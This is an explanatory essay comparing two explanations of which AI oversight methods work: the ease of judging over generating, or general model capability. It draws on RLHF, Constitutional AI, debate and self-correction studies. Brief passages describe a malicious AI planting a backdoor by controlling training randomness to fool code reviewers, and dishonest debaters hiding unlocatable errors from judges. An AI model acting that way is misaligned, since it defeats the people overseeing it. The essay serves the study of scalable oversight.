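# Does the verification asymmetry predict which AI safety methods work better than general capability does?

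## What are the two explanations?

Developers first train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict text. Then a judge marks some of the model's answers as better than others, and further training makes answers like the better ones more likely. At first people made most of these judgements, but that becomes difficult when models do work that people struggle to check, such as writing a large program with subtle bugs. Researchers call this the problem of scalable oversight. Several safety methods address it by using a model to do part of the judging.

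Small language models gained little from these methods, while larger ones gained a good deal. One explanation is that the methods only need a model to judge work, which is easier than producing it. A simpler explanation is that larger models do everything better, including safety methods. Developers who accept the simpler explanation can expect a stronger model to fix most failures, but those who accept the first should worry about tasks whose answers are hard to check, however strong the model is.

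### Generation, discrimination and critique

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained models to write summaries and critique them. In one example, the task is to summarise the setting of a short story about a quiet king who takes the narrator adventuring. The story ends with thanks to "king Steve. Minecraft Steve." The summary places the story in a medieval kingdom and leaves out that the kingdom is in a video game.

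Writing that summary is generation, or producing an answer to a task. Deciding whether the summary is correct or good is verification, or judging, which can take the form of discrimination or critique. Discrimination gives only a verdict or a score, in this case "yes, the summary has a flaw". Critique describes the flaw in words that a person can check, in this case that the summary should mention that the setting is a video game. The critique lets a human evaluator check the last line of the passage instead of searching the whole passage for the flaw.

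The generator model produces answers and the judge model evaluates them. One model can do both. Saunders and colleagues trained a single model on all the tasks together, so that the critic would have whatever knowledge the summariser had.

In AI feedback, a model reads two responses to the same request and picks the one that better fits a written principle, such as avoiding help with illegal acts. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained a scoring model on such picks and used its scores as the reward to train an assistant.

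Saunders and colleagues tested critique assistance, in which a model writes critiques of an answer and a human evaluator reads them before deciding what is wrong with it. The model does much of the searching for flaws.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method called debate, in which two models take turns defending their own answers and attacking each other's claims, and a judge picks the winner. The judge was meant to be a person, but in most debates a model trained to predict human verdicts would take that person's place.

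A method is viable if a model gets better results with it than without it. Scale means model size or training compute, or a training loss that researchers use in their place.

### Three readings of the asymmetry hypothesis

The verification asymmetry is the difference in difficulty between judging an answer and producing one. The asymmetry hypothesis is the claim that this difference predicts which safety methods work, and at what scale. That claim has at least three interpretations, and evidence for one may have no bearing on the others.

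On the task reading, methods work on tasks where checking is easier than producing. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) proposed training AI agents on learned human judgements. They explicitly assumed that, for many tasks we care about, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, where "easier" could mean needing less labour, less effort or fewer insights. They made an exception for yes-or-no questions, because judging whether "yes" is right more or less requires answering the question. But they argued that this exception disappears once the user also asks for an explanation, which is usually easier to evaluate than to write.

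The task reading can explain why critiques help with one kind of task and fail with another. Because it doesn't refer to model size, it needs a further assumption about how well models of a particular scale can judge to explain why critiques started to help at that scale.

On the gap reading, a method's gain follows the measured difference between a model's judging and its generating. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, gave that difference a definition. Let J(f) be the average quality of the answers from a generator f. A judge g scores the answers, and the experimenter keeps only those with high scores, or gives them more weight. The generation-verification gap is the gain in quality:

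gap(f, g) = J(f, reweighted by g's scores) − J(f)

Suppose a model answers one maths problem 128 times and 40% of the answers are right. If 55% of the answers the judge keeps are right, the gap is 15 percentage points. Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides this gain by the largest possible gain, here 15/60, or 25%. They did so because even an excellent judge can add almost nothing when the generator is already right 99% of the time.

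A judge that is often wrong can still produce a positive gap, because its scores only have to correlate with correctness among the generator's own answers. The gap reading also risks circularity. Sampling several answers and keeping the highest-scoring one is itself a common technique, best-of-n, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) describes easier verification as the technique's working premise. Claiming that the gap predicts the gain from best-of-n is therefore close to claiming that the gain predicts itself. The gap reading is informative only when a gap measured by filtering predicts something else, such as the benefit of a debate.

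On the threshold reading, methods that need only judging start to work at a smaller scale than methods that need equally good generation. Constitutional AI contains both kinds. In its first stage, a model criticises its own harmful response and then rewrites it, which requires generation. In its second stage, a model only picks the better of two responses. If the threshold reading is right, a model too small to write a good revision should already be able to pick one out.

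Irving and colleagues relied on something like this when they assumed that the model predicting human verdicts need not be as smart as the debaters. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical argument for long chains of logical deduction. Roughly, a checker can examine every step of a written-out deduction at once, but finding the deduction often requires taking the steps in order. A transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. That is enough to check a deduction, but finding one belongs to a much harder class of problems. However, the argument concerns only what a network could compute in one pass. Training may not teach the network to check, and a model that writes out intermediate steps gets many passes at finding the answer.

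### The capability hypothesis

General capability is what a model's scores on many different benchmarks have in common. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) measures it with a single number. Ren and colleagues collected the scores of a few dozen models on tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning, and computed the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that varies most across models. For chat models, it captured about 70% of the variation in scores. It also rose with scores on many benchmarks designed to measure safety, and *Safetywashing* concludes that greater general capability alone can raise results on many of them.

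The capability hypothesis is that general capability alone predicts which safety methods work, because stronger models make every method work better. It extends an idea about benchmarks to methods.

The capability hypothesis is a more serious rival than "bigger is better" suggests. To judge the Minecraft summary, a model has to read the passage, follow the instruction, notice an omission and answer in the requested format. To write a critique, it must also put the omission into words. All of these skills tend to improve with scale, and the method can fail if any one of them is missing. The hypothesis can therefore explain why a method starts working fairly suddenly, without assuming that judging is easier than some other task. Song and colleagues offer this kind of explanation for finding no gap in some small models, which they say lacked a minimum of instruction-following and reasoning ability.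 Bai and colleagues found that models identify harms better as their general capabilities improve.

The capability hypothesis is also compatible with the asymmetry. Even if judging is easier than producing at every scale, a model's general capability score may already be enough to predict whether AI feedback will work with it, and knowing how checkable the task is may not improve the prediction. Ren and colleagues' evidence does not establish this, because they correlated safety scores with capability across models, while viability concerns how much a method improves the results of the same model.

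Jan Leike, a co-author of both the reward modelling and the critique papers, treated the two ideas as separate. Leike's essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) defends OpenAI's plan to have AI systems do alignment research, and it lists five sources of optimism. The third is that evaluation is easier than generation. The fifth is "conviction in language models", the expectation that they will keep getting smarter until they outdo people at any task that takes in a limited amount of text and produces text. The plan needs both smart models to do the research and easy evaluation so that people can tell whether the research is any good.

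So a leading proponent of the asymmetry treated the two claims as separable, but that does not settle which one explains the results Leike had seen. Leike offered two guesses about why model-written critiques help evaluators: perhaps the human labellers were not very careful, or perhaps models that are not very smart are still good at noticing random flaws. The second guess is a small-scale version of the threshold reading.

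### Why judging might be easier in general

The best-known argument comes from computer science. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class whose solutions it can check quickly, where "quickly" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to explain the difference. Filling in the grid can be painstaking, but checking a completed one takes seconds. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems are harder to solve than to check. The question was still open in late November 2026, although OpenAI and Anthropic had just published proofs about a related mathematical question.

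A proof that P ≠ NP would change little for safety methods, because the conjecture is about the hardest cases as problems grow without limit, and a safety method deals with one summary of one passage. *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on a complexity theory blog, separates the formal conjecture from what computers can solve in practice, and argues that AI already gives us most of the benefits that P = NP would bring. If so, models can close much of the practical gap between checking and solving even if P ≠ NP.

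Irving and colleagues took the analogy further. A judge who can only do quick computations can solve problems in P alone and can check proposed solutions to problems in NP. By judging a debate of many rounds between perfect players, the same judge can decide problems in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One of their examples is counting the primes up to some enormous number. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half is false, and Bob points to that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. A range of 2ⁿ numbers takes about n rounds.

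Irving and colleagues call these arguments analogies only, and the theorem assumes perfect players. It shows how far a weak judge can get with extremely strong debaters, but gives no reason to think weak debaters would be enough. If debate fails with small models, that is therefore not evidence against either hypothesis.

Leike's essay gives everyday examples. Football spectators who could never play professionally can see who is winning. Buyers can compare smartphones they could not build. In research, a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write, and its four reviews take about 12 hours in total. Yet reviewing committees agreed 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper.

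The 77% agreement rate is less impressive than it looks, because two committees that each accepted a random quarter of the papers would agree on 62.5% of them (0.25² + 0.75²). Committees that agree can also both be wrong. Leike draws the suitably narrow conclusion that the claim holds at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS. The sports example has a selection problem. As Leike points out, nobody would watch a sport if they could not tell who was ahead, so popular sports are bound to be easy to evaluate. Where buyers cannot judge quality, as with nutritional supplements, bad products often flood the market. Easy evaluation seems to be common in activities that people have built around it, but whether alignment research is such an activity is an open question.

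Leike's talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023) gives an example closer to a safety method. People are poor at finding all the bugs in a large codebase, but they can much more easily check a report that a particular line misbehaves on a particular input. This is a good reason to prefer critiques to bare verdicts. Some model still has to find the bug, though, and finding a subtle one may take as much skill as writing the code.

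*The Future of Facts* (2026) suggests a different source of asymmetry for language models, the difference between recognising a name on a list and recalling it unaided. A model verifying a factual claim chooses between a few words, such as "true" and "false", but to generate the fact it must get a whole sequence of words right, and each step adds to the difficulty. Comparing verification and generation scores requires care, because random guessing gets about half of true-or-false questions right.

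Jason Wei, an AI researcher, proposed the "verifier's law" in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). It holds that the more verifiable a task is, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and predicts that AI will solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the result closely tracks quality, and the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. Preparation can help a task meet these conditions. For example, an answer key makes competition maths trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does the same for many coding problems.

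As evidence for the law, Wei observes that most benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. Wei also admits that a benchmark without easy verification would struggle to become popular, which weakens the inference. A larger problem with using the law here is that its clearest cases depend on answer keys and tests, while researchers want AI feedback and debate for tasks that have neither. Also, if the law is true, models become most capable at the tasks whose answers are easiest to check, so success on those tasks supports both hypotheses equally.

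### Where judging is harder

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects that the argument from computer science draws on a biased sample. NP is by definition the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking is easier than solving among problems where checking is easy, which is a much less exciting claim. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, anyone who can program can write a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running, such as a single line that prints a word. But no algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program halts in every case.

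One reply is that a reviewer who cannot tell whether a program halts can send it back and ask for a plainer one. This seems right when the author is honest. It works less well against an author who wants to deceive the reviewer, because that author will send a program that obviously appears to halt. Software security has the same problem, since a defender has to look everywhere for the one flaw an attacker needs to hide. Once somebody points to the flaw, however, confirming it is often quick, which is again the argument for critique and debate.

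Wentworth's example therefore shows that the task reading doesn't always hold, and it gives a reason not to trust an unaided judge's verdict alone. It does little to weaken the threshold reading, because whether some programs defeat every possible checker has no obvious bearing on whether a small model can pick the better of two summaries.

Several of Wei's own examples support Wentworth's view. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes as much work as adding them. Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* also cites a study in which language models were better at writing test oracles, code that states what a program should do, than at telling which oracles were correct.

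Leike gives further exceptions. Writing your signature is easier than telling whether a given squiggle is yours. It is also easy to hash a picture of a dog (scramble it into a string of data that nobody can turn back into the picture), but very hard to tell whether a given string came from a dog picture. In both cases the producer has information that the judge lacks. Which task is easier depends on who holds the information. An audience member at Leike's talk gave the example of digital signatures, which are very hard to produce without the secret key but which everyone can verify.

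These exceptions make it important, for safety methods, to consider what a generator might have that its judge lacks. Leike's essay describes a malicious AI system that plants a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, by controlling only the randomness used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would approve the code. Leike is also unsure how far evaluation stays easier when the reviewer cannot run the code for fear of what it will do. Rewriting the code from scratch could be less work than finding the hidden flaw. A more capable judge might well do better in both situations, but not because checking was easier than generating.

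## Why does the history of safety methods fit both explanations?

Both explanations have to account for the same few methods, which researchers developed between 2017 and 2023. The oldest did not need a large model.

### Learning from human preferences

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari video games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. Instead, contractors watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened. A typical pair took them three to five seconds. A separate network, the reward predictor, learned to predict their picks, and the agent trained to earn as much predicted reward as it could. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the predictor's probability that a person prefers clip 1 is

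P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

These networks were tiny. The predictor for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the one for Atari works out to at most a few hundred thousand parameters (adjustable numbers), compared with billions in today's language models. Yet with 700 human comparisons, the robots nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. With 5,500, agents made substantial progress on most of the seven Atari games.

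Training on human comparisons was meant for tasks where people can recognise good behaviour but may not be able to demonstrate it, so it applies the task reading of the asymmetry hypothesis. For example, people taught a simulated hopping robot to do backflips by making 900 comparisons of its behaviour in under an hour.

Christiano and colleagues also came closer than anyone else in this history to testing judging on its own. In some runs they replaced the contractors with a synthetic judge that always preferred the clip with the higher true score. In the game Qbert, agents with the synthetic judge eventually did about as well as agents trained directly on the score. With human judges, the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of Qbert are confusing. So the method failed where judging was hard for people, as the asymmetry hypothesis predicts. But in Breakout and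 Space Invaders, agents with the synthetic judge never matched agents trained on the score, so accurate judging was not always enough. The human results also come from a single run per game.

In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) added expert demonstrations to the approach, and it beat pure imitation in seven of nine games.

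RLHF was harder to apply to text. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Paul Christiano recalls building a prototype with language models in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI. It used LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one piece at a time, and "didn't look promising enough to scale up". In 2018 Geoffrey Irving started a larger team at OpenAI to work on the same problem, and the team finished its first language-model project in 2019.

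### Constitutional AI

In Constitutional AI, a language model judged which responses were less harmful, while people still judged which were more helpful. Before relying on the model's judgements, Bai and colleagues tested how good they were. Models already scored well over 90% on 221 older comparisons between two responses, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Larger models picked the better response more often, and they did significantly better when they reasoned in writing before choosing. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion parameters would rival scoring models trained on several hundred thousand human judgements.

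These plots show that judging improves with model size, which both hypotheses predict. Bai and colleagues did not measure how well each model produced harmless responses to the same prompts, on a scale comparable with its judging, which they would have needed to do to separate the hypotheses. They also did not state a minimum model size, and their main training runs used 52B models.

For the first stage of the method, Bai and colleagues compared critique followed by revision with direct revision. Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful but made no noticeable difference for large models. This result doesn't fit easily with the view that critique is a skill that comes with scale. Although the 52B model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, its revisions were still generally less harmful than the original responses. Perhaps a critique mostly restates what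 the revision should fix, which helps small models but is unnecessary for large ones. If so, the benefit has little to do with how well the model judges responses.

### Moral self-correction

Ganguli, Askell and colleagues (*The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, 2023) tested whether models give less biased answers when asked to. They used models of eight sizes, from 810 million to 175 billion parameters, all trained on the same human feedback. One test question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber, and asks who was uncomfortable using the phone. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. In the 175-billion-parameter model, a request to avoid stereotypes cut the bias score by about 43%. Asking the model to think about how to avoid bias before answering cut it by about 84%. The researchers concluded that the ability to reduce bias on request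 emerges at 22 billion parameters.

That threshold is less certain than it sounds. On the stereotype questions, models smaller than 22B had bias scores close to zero even without the request, so there was almost no measured bias to correct. A test on law class admissions has the same problem. Models smaller than 52B treated Black and white students about equally. The 52B model was about 15% less likely to admit Black students without the request, and about 5% more likely to admit them with it.

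The third test was the only one in which small models had a bias to correct. It asked models to fill in a missing pronoun in sentences about people with various occupations, such as nurses. At every size, the models' choices correlated at about 0.6 with the real share of women in each occupation, and the request lowered this correlation only in models with 22B parameters or more. So in one of the three tests, self-correction appeared only in larger models even though the bias was present at every size.

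This method also probably doesn't involve judging, because the request comes before the answer and the model never evaluates a draft. Ganguli and colleagues credit two abilities, following instructions and understanding concepts such as discrimination, but their experiments do not separate them. When they asked the 175B model to match the real employment statistics instead, it did so almost perfectly, which looks more like following instructions than moral judgement.

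In *Smaller Large Language Models Can Do Moral Self-Correction*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) soon found a lower threshold. They tested seven models from 355 million to 70 billion parameters, and self-correction worked from 3.8B upwards. The 3.8B model, Microsoft's Phi-3, beat even the 70B model on the stereotype questions, with and without the request to self-correct, which they attribute to its safety training. They also note that no openly available family of models keeps architecture and training the same across that range of sizes, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of size. When they asked for biased answers, the 7B and 70B models became more biased on every test, which again suggests that the method depends on following instructions.

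Two later papers support the same view. *Moral Self-correction is Not An Innate Capability in Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could distinguish between their own outputs on moral grounds, and concluded that the models are not "morally sensitive". Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Convergence of Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, repeated the self-correction instructions over several rounds. They argue that the instructions activate moral concepts, which reduce the model's uncertainty until its performance stabilizes.

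One finding weakly supports the threshold reading. Ganguli and colleagues cite earlier work in which models with at most 11B parameters could recognise stereotypes and toxic language in their own text. If models can recognise these problems at 11B but correct them only at 22B, the ability to judge came before the ability to correct. But those sizes come from different models and tests, and the result at 3.8B removes the gap between them.

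### Early debates

Irving and colleagues wanted to test debate in ordinary language, but in 2018 they considered dialogue models too weak, so they used pictures of handwritten digits instead. The judge, a small image classifier, saw only six pixels of each picture. Two players who could see the whole picture claimed that it showed different digits, and took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were random, but the honest player won 88.9% of debates when the players chose them. Debate therefore worked with a very small judge, but the players were search programs that tried 10,000 continuations before each move and could consult the judge while doing so. No debater made from a language model plays nearly that well.

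*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes experiments that OpenAI ran in the second half of 2019, in which people debated in ordinary language. Two people who understood a physics problem argued for different answers, one right and one wrong, in front of a judge who did not understand it. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak parts of their argument. Debates did not work reliably even with smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them.

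Stricter rules fixed some of these problems, but then a worse one appeared. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that a dishonest debater could often build a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate. Their example is a huge number that mathematicians know is not prime. The dishonest debater says it has no prime factor smaller than some number X, and none larger than X. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot say which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular trick would defeat debate, but they could construct less obvious versions for every physics question they were studying.

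In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave people 90 seconds to answer a question about a story of roughly 5,000 words. Selected quotations from the story helped them, but adding written arguments for the right and wrong answers did not help any further. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added counter-arguments and allowed five minutes. Judges who saw only the story and quotations answered 74.8% of questions correctly, compared with 72.2% for those who also saw the arguments and counter-arguments, a difference that was not statistically significant.

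After these failures, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that debates between trained models made judges more accurate, so the question remained open.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Who judged | Smallest model at which it worked | Did the study separate judging from general skill? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, Atari and robots, 2017 (Christiano and colleagues) | People, and a small network that predicted their picks | Tiny networks | Partly: some runs used a synthetic judge |
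| Preferences, LSTM prototype, 2017 | People, according to the plan | None | No published results |
| Debate about digits, 2018 (Irving and colleagues) | A small image classifier | The small classifier | No |
| Debate about physics, 2019 (Barnes and colleagues) | People | Not reliable even with people | No |
| Debate about stories, 2022 (Parrish and colleagues) | People | No gain even with people | No |
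| Constitutional AI, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | A language model | 52B in the main runs, no minimum given | No |
| Moral self-correction, 2023 (Ganguli and colleagues) | No separate judge | 22B, later 3.8B | No |

A supporter of the asymmetry hypothesis can give a plausible account of this table. Methods worked where judging was easy. A contractor needs only a few seconds to see which clip is better, and a model only has to pick the less harmful of two responses. Debate failed on physics problems, where a layperson struggles to check the argument. The LSTM prototype doesn't fit, because it failed even though people can easily judge short texts. The supporter can reply that easy judging was never supposed to make up for a generator that can't write. Moral self-correction doesn't fit either, unless we count thinking about bias as a kind of judging.

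A supporter of the capability hypothesis can explain this history just as well. With language models, the weak LSTMs of 2017 gave disappointing results, and the successes came later with much larger models. The tiny networks that learned Atari and Phi-3, a 3.8B model that beat a 70B one, are harder to fit, but the supporter can answer that Atari needs little capability and that Phi-3 is more capable than its size suggests. The human debates are harder still to explain, since people in 2019 were far more capable than any language model, though a debate may need more capability than even people have.

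None of these replies is unreasonable, but each side can add them after seeing the result. "Easy to judge" and "capable enough" are both flexible terms, and almost nobody whose work is in the table measured either one independently of whether the method worked.

### What do Atari and the LSTM prototype show?

The two 2017 projects look at first like a natural experiment. In both, people were meant to compare outputs, and only the generator's task differed. If easy judging were enough for success, the text version should have worked too.

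It probably lacked a good enough generator. Comparisons can only steer a model towards things it sometimes does. An agent pressing buttons at random will occasionally shoot an enemy ship, and a contractor can reward that, but a weak language model may never write a paragraph worth rewarding. This counts against the strongest version of the task reading, that only the ease of judging matters.

This gives little support to the capability hypothesis, though. Each Atari network had enough skill at its own game but practically no general capability, since it could play only that game. The pair suggests that a generator needs some minimum skill at its own task. That claim is weaker than the capability hypothesis, and most supporters of the asymmetry would accept it.

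Even this conclusion is shaky, because the judge's task differed as well as the generator's. In the Atari work, a reward predictor that had learned from people did most of the judging. On text, a predictor has to read, which is much harder than noticing an explosion on a screen. The prototype may have disappointed because its learned judge was poor. Christiano's recollection includes no task, model size or score, and "not promising enough to scale up" describes a decision about where to spend effort rather than a measured failure.

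### Why is a good fit weak evidence?

Suppose you start out undecided between the two hypotheses. For illustration, say you give a history roughly like this one a 60% chance if the asymmetry hypothesis is true and a 50% chance if the capability hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then moves the odds from 1:1 to 6:5, so your confidence in the asymmetry hypothesis rises from 50% to about 55%. Evidence that both hypotheses explain about equally well should hardly change your mind.

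There are also few cases, and they are not independent. Dario Amodei, now the CEO of Anthropic, co-wrote all four original papers in the table that report a success. The two successes with large language models, Constitutional AI and moral self-correction, came from Anthropic within three months of each other. Researchers who share models, training methods and ideas about what is worth trying tend to produce similar results.

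How people choose the cases matters even more. A list of safety methods that needed scale can't show whether safety methods generally need scale, because it leaves out those that worked on tiny networks, such as the ones in the Atari and digit-debate experiments. In a fair test, researchers would choose the methods without knowing how they turned out, and then look up the results.

Unpublished failures make the two explanations harder to tell apart. Outsiders know about the LSTM prototype because Christiano mentioned it in passing in a post defending the research against critics. Without that mention, the public history of learning from human preferences on language models at OpenAI would begin with a finished project in 2019. The debate studies by Parrish and colleagues are unusual in putting a null result in the title. When small-scale failures go unreported, readers can't see the point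 at which a method starts to work, and the threshold reading makes predictions about that point. Unreported failures at large scale make the capability hypothesis look better supported than it is, because they are the cases in which a stronger model did not help.

"Worked" also means different things in different rows. Barnes and colleagues gave up on comparing debate with simpler baselines and instead aimed for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time. A debate format that raised accuracy from 60% to 80% would fail that standard but still count as viable.

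Finally, scale was only one of several things that changed. Between the 2017 prototype and the 2019 project, OpenAI put together a larger team and built what Christiano calls significant infrastructure, and transformers arrived. Bai and colleagues note that their base models had improved since their earlier work, and they also told raters to penalise evasive answers. Ganguli and colleagues used the same feedback data at every model size, which makes their comparison between sizes the cleanest in the table, but their method has no separate judge.

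### Did anyone predict this in advance?

Supporters of the asymmetry can reasonably answer the charge of hindsight by saying that they stated the idea before most of the successes, and the dates largely support this. Christiano's first post about training AI on human evaluations dates from 2015. The 2017 Atari paper was already aimed at tasks where people can recognise success but not necessarily demonstrate it. In May 2018 Irving and colleagues assumed that judging debates is easier than debating, and later that year Leike and colleagues stated the general assumption in their paper on reward modelling. OpenAI's first finished project on language models followed in 2019, and Constitutional AI in December 2022. Only Leike's well-known defence of the principle, *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, came after much of the evidence it cites, including the 2022 study of model-written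 critiques.

But none of these early statements predicted the model size at which a method would start to work, or the order in which methods would succeed. Leike writes in the essay that it had seemed reasonably likely that the 2017 method would not work, because another technique for training two networks together had taken years to become stable. Leike also found the critique result surprisingly strong. So at least one prominent believer in easy evaluation did not expect some of the main successes that people now cite as evidence for it.

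The early work did include one testable prediction. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. Informal games seemed to support this. Two people argued about whether a hidden photo showed a cat or a dog, and the honest player usually won. But in the physics debates of 2019, dishonest debaters often avoided being refuted. If the asymmetry's early successes count as confirmed predictions, this result counts as a failed one, at least for debates between people without strict rules.

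The capability hypothesis goes back just as far. The 2018 debate paper postponed experiments that combined human judges with machine debaters until models became better at language. The paper therefore predicted both that judging would be easier than debating and that debate would have to wait for more capable models.

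## How can two causes that rise together be told apart?

Larger models usually judge better, write better answers and score higher on general tests, so a method that depends on only one of these abilities will seem to depend on all of them.

### Five models on a line

Suppose a developer has five models whose ability, t, runs from 1 to 5. Each model scores 20 + 12t out of 100 on a generation test and 50 + 8t on a judging test. A safety method works once the judging score reaches 75. The developer doesn't know this rule and sees only the scores and whether the method worked.

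| Ability (t) | Generation | Judging | Judging minus generation | Does the method work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 58 | 26 | No |
| 2 | 44 | 66 | 22 | No |
| 3 | 56 | 74 | 18 | No |
| 4 | 68 | 82 | 14 | Yes |
| 5 | 80 | 90 | 10 | Yes |

Judging reaches 75 when t = (75 − 50)/8 = 3.125, and generation is then 20 + 12 × 3.125 = 57.5. The developer could conclude that the method needs a judging score of 75, an ability of 3.125 or a generation score of 57.5, and all three rules fit the table perfectly. Testing a thousand more models from the same line wouldn't help, because each would satisfy either all three rules or none.

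The gap shrinks from 18 to 14 just as the method starts to work, so a developer who expected gains to follow the gap would wrongly conclude that the asymmetry hypothesis had failed. In this example, the method depends on judging ability, and the threshold reading is correct. If the method had needed a score of 75 in generation instead, it would have started to work only at t = 4.6.

A single model whose judging and generation scores didn't follow the usual trend could show which rule is correct. If a model scored 80 on judging but only 50 on generation, the method would work under the judging rule and fail under the generation rule.

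### What a correlation of 0.98 does

Real scores for judging and general capability are never perfectly correlated, so regression can in principle estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. To do this, it relies on models whose judging is unusually good or bad for their general capability. When the two predictors are strongly correlated (collinearity), there are few such models and the estimates become imprecise.

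The variance inflation factor measures the damage. If R² is the share of one predictor's variation that the other predictors account for, then

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

With two predictors, R² is the square of their correlation. A correlation of 0.98 gives R² = 0.9604, which multiplies the variance of each estimated effect by 1/(1 − 0.9604), or about 25, compared with uncorrelated predictors. The standard error is therefore about 5 times as large. An estimate of 0.5 ± 0.1 would become 0.5 ± 0.5, which is compatible with no effect. Recovering the lost precision would take about 25 times as many models. *Linear regression reporting practices for health researchers, a cross-sectional meta-research study* gives 10 as the value of this factor that usually signals trouble, and mentions a stricter proposal of 3. Two predictors reach 10 at a correlation of about 0.95.

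Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran into this problem when studying how much of the general factor behind benchmark scores reflects newer models being better. Among 58 models, removing the effect of release date lowered the main factor's share of the common variation by 16.5 percentage points. Removing the effect of training compute as well should have produced a larger drop, but the drop was only 9.3 points. Zhu thinks this is probably because later models are also larger, so the two predictors split the variation they share.

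Unequal measurement error adds a bias on top of the imprecision. Suppose judging is the real cause, but the researcher measures it with one short test and measures general capability with the average of a dozen benchmarks. The capability score then contains less noise, so the regression will attribute some of the effect of judging to general capability.

Collinearity does little harm to predictions as long as new models resemble old ones. A developer who only wants to know whether a method will work with the next, larger model can use any of the three rules. The choice of rule matters when the developer does something new, such as training a small model specifically to judge.

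### Partial correlation

Researchers often report a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between two quantities after removing what a third predicts about each of them. For judging skill J, the benefit of a method B and general capability C, the formula is

r(J,B given C) = [r(J,B) − r(J,C) × r(C,B)] / √[(1 − r(J,C)²)(1 − r(C,B)²)]

Suppose judging correlates with the benefit at 0.80, capability correlates with it at 0.82, and the two predictors correlate with each other at 0.98. The partial correlation for judging, controlling for capability, is −0.03, so judging seems to add nothing beyond capability. If judging correlated with the benefit at 0.84, the partial correlation would be 0.32. With a few dozen models, a difference of 0.04 could easily arise by chance, so the same underlying relationship could produce either result.

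*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) tested whether commonsense tests predict models' performance on other tasks. With controls for model size, model family and scores on other benchmarks, no partial correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Some of the estimates were still large, though, and the small number of models limited the study's power, so the null result doesn't show that only general capability matters.

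A correlation across questions can also differ widely from one across models. In *Do Before You Judge*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025) applied the same formula to individual questions. They correlated whether a model solved a question with whether it correctly judged another model's answer to it, holding constant whether that answer was right. They needed this adjustment because most of the judges were biased towards accepting answers, and so did well whenever the answer was correct. Their analysis shows whether a model judges better on the questions it can solve, but not whether models that solve more questions are better judges overall.

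### Why difference scores mislead

Subtracting a model's generation score from its judging score gives a measure of the asymmetry that has less room to grow as models improve, because scores can't exceed 100%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) measures a judge's gain in the same way as the generation-verification gap, by how much filtering raises the share of correct answers. If a generator is right 40% of the time and 70% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is 30 points. If a stronger generator is right 90% of the time and 97% of the accepted answers are right, the gain is only 7 points, even though the second judge achieved 70% of the possible improvement and the first achieved 50%. The relative gap measures this share, which corrects for the limit, but it becomes unstable when almost no errors are left. Lin and colleagues excluded a set of school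 maths problems from part of their analysis because the best models got too few of them wrong.

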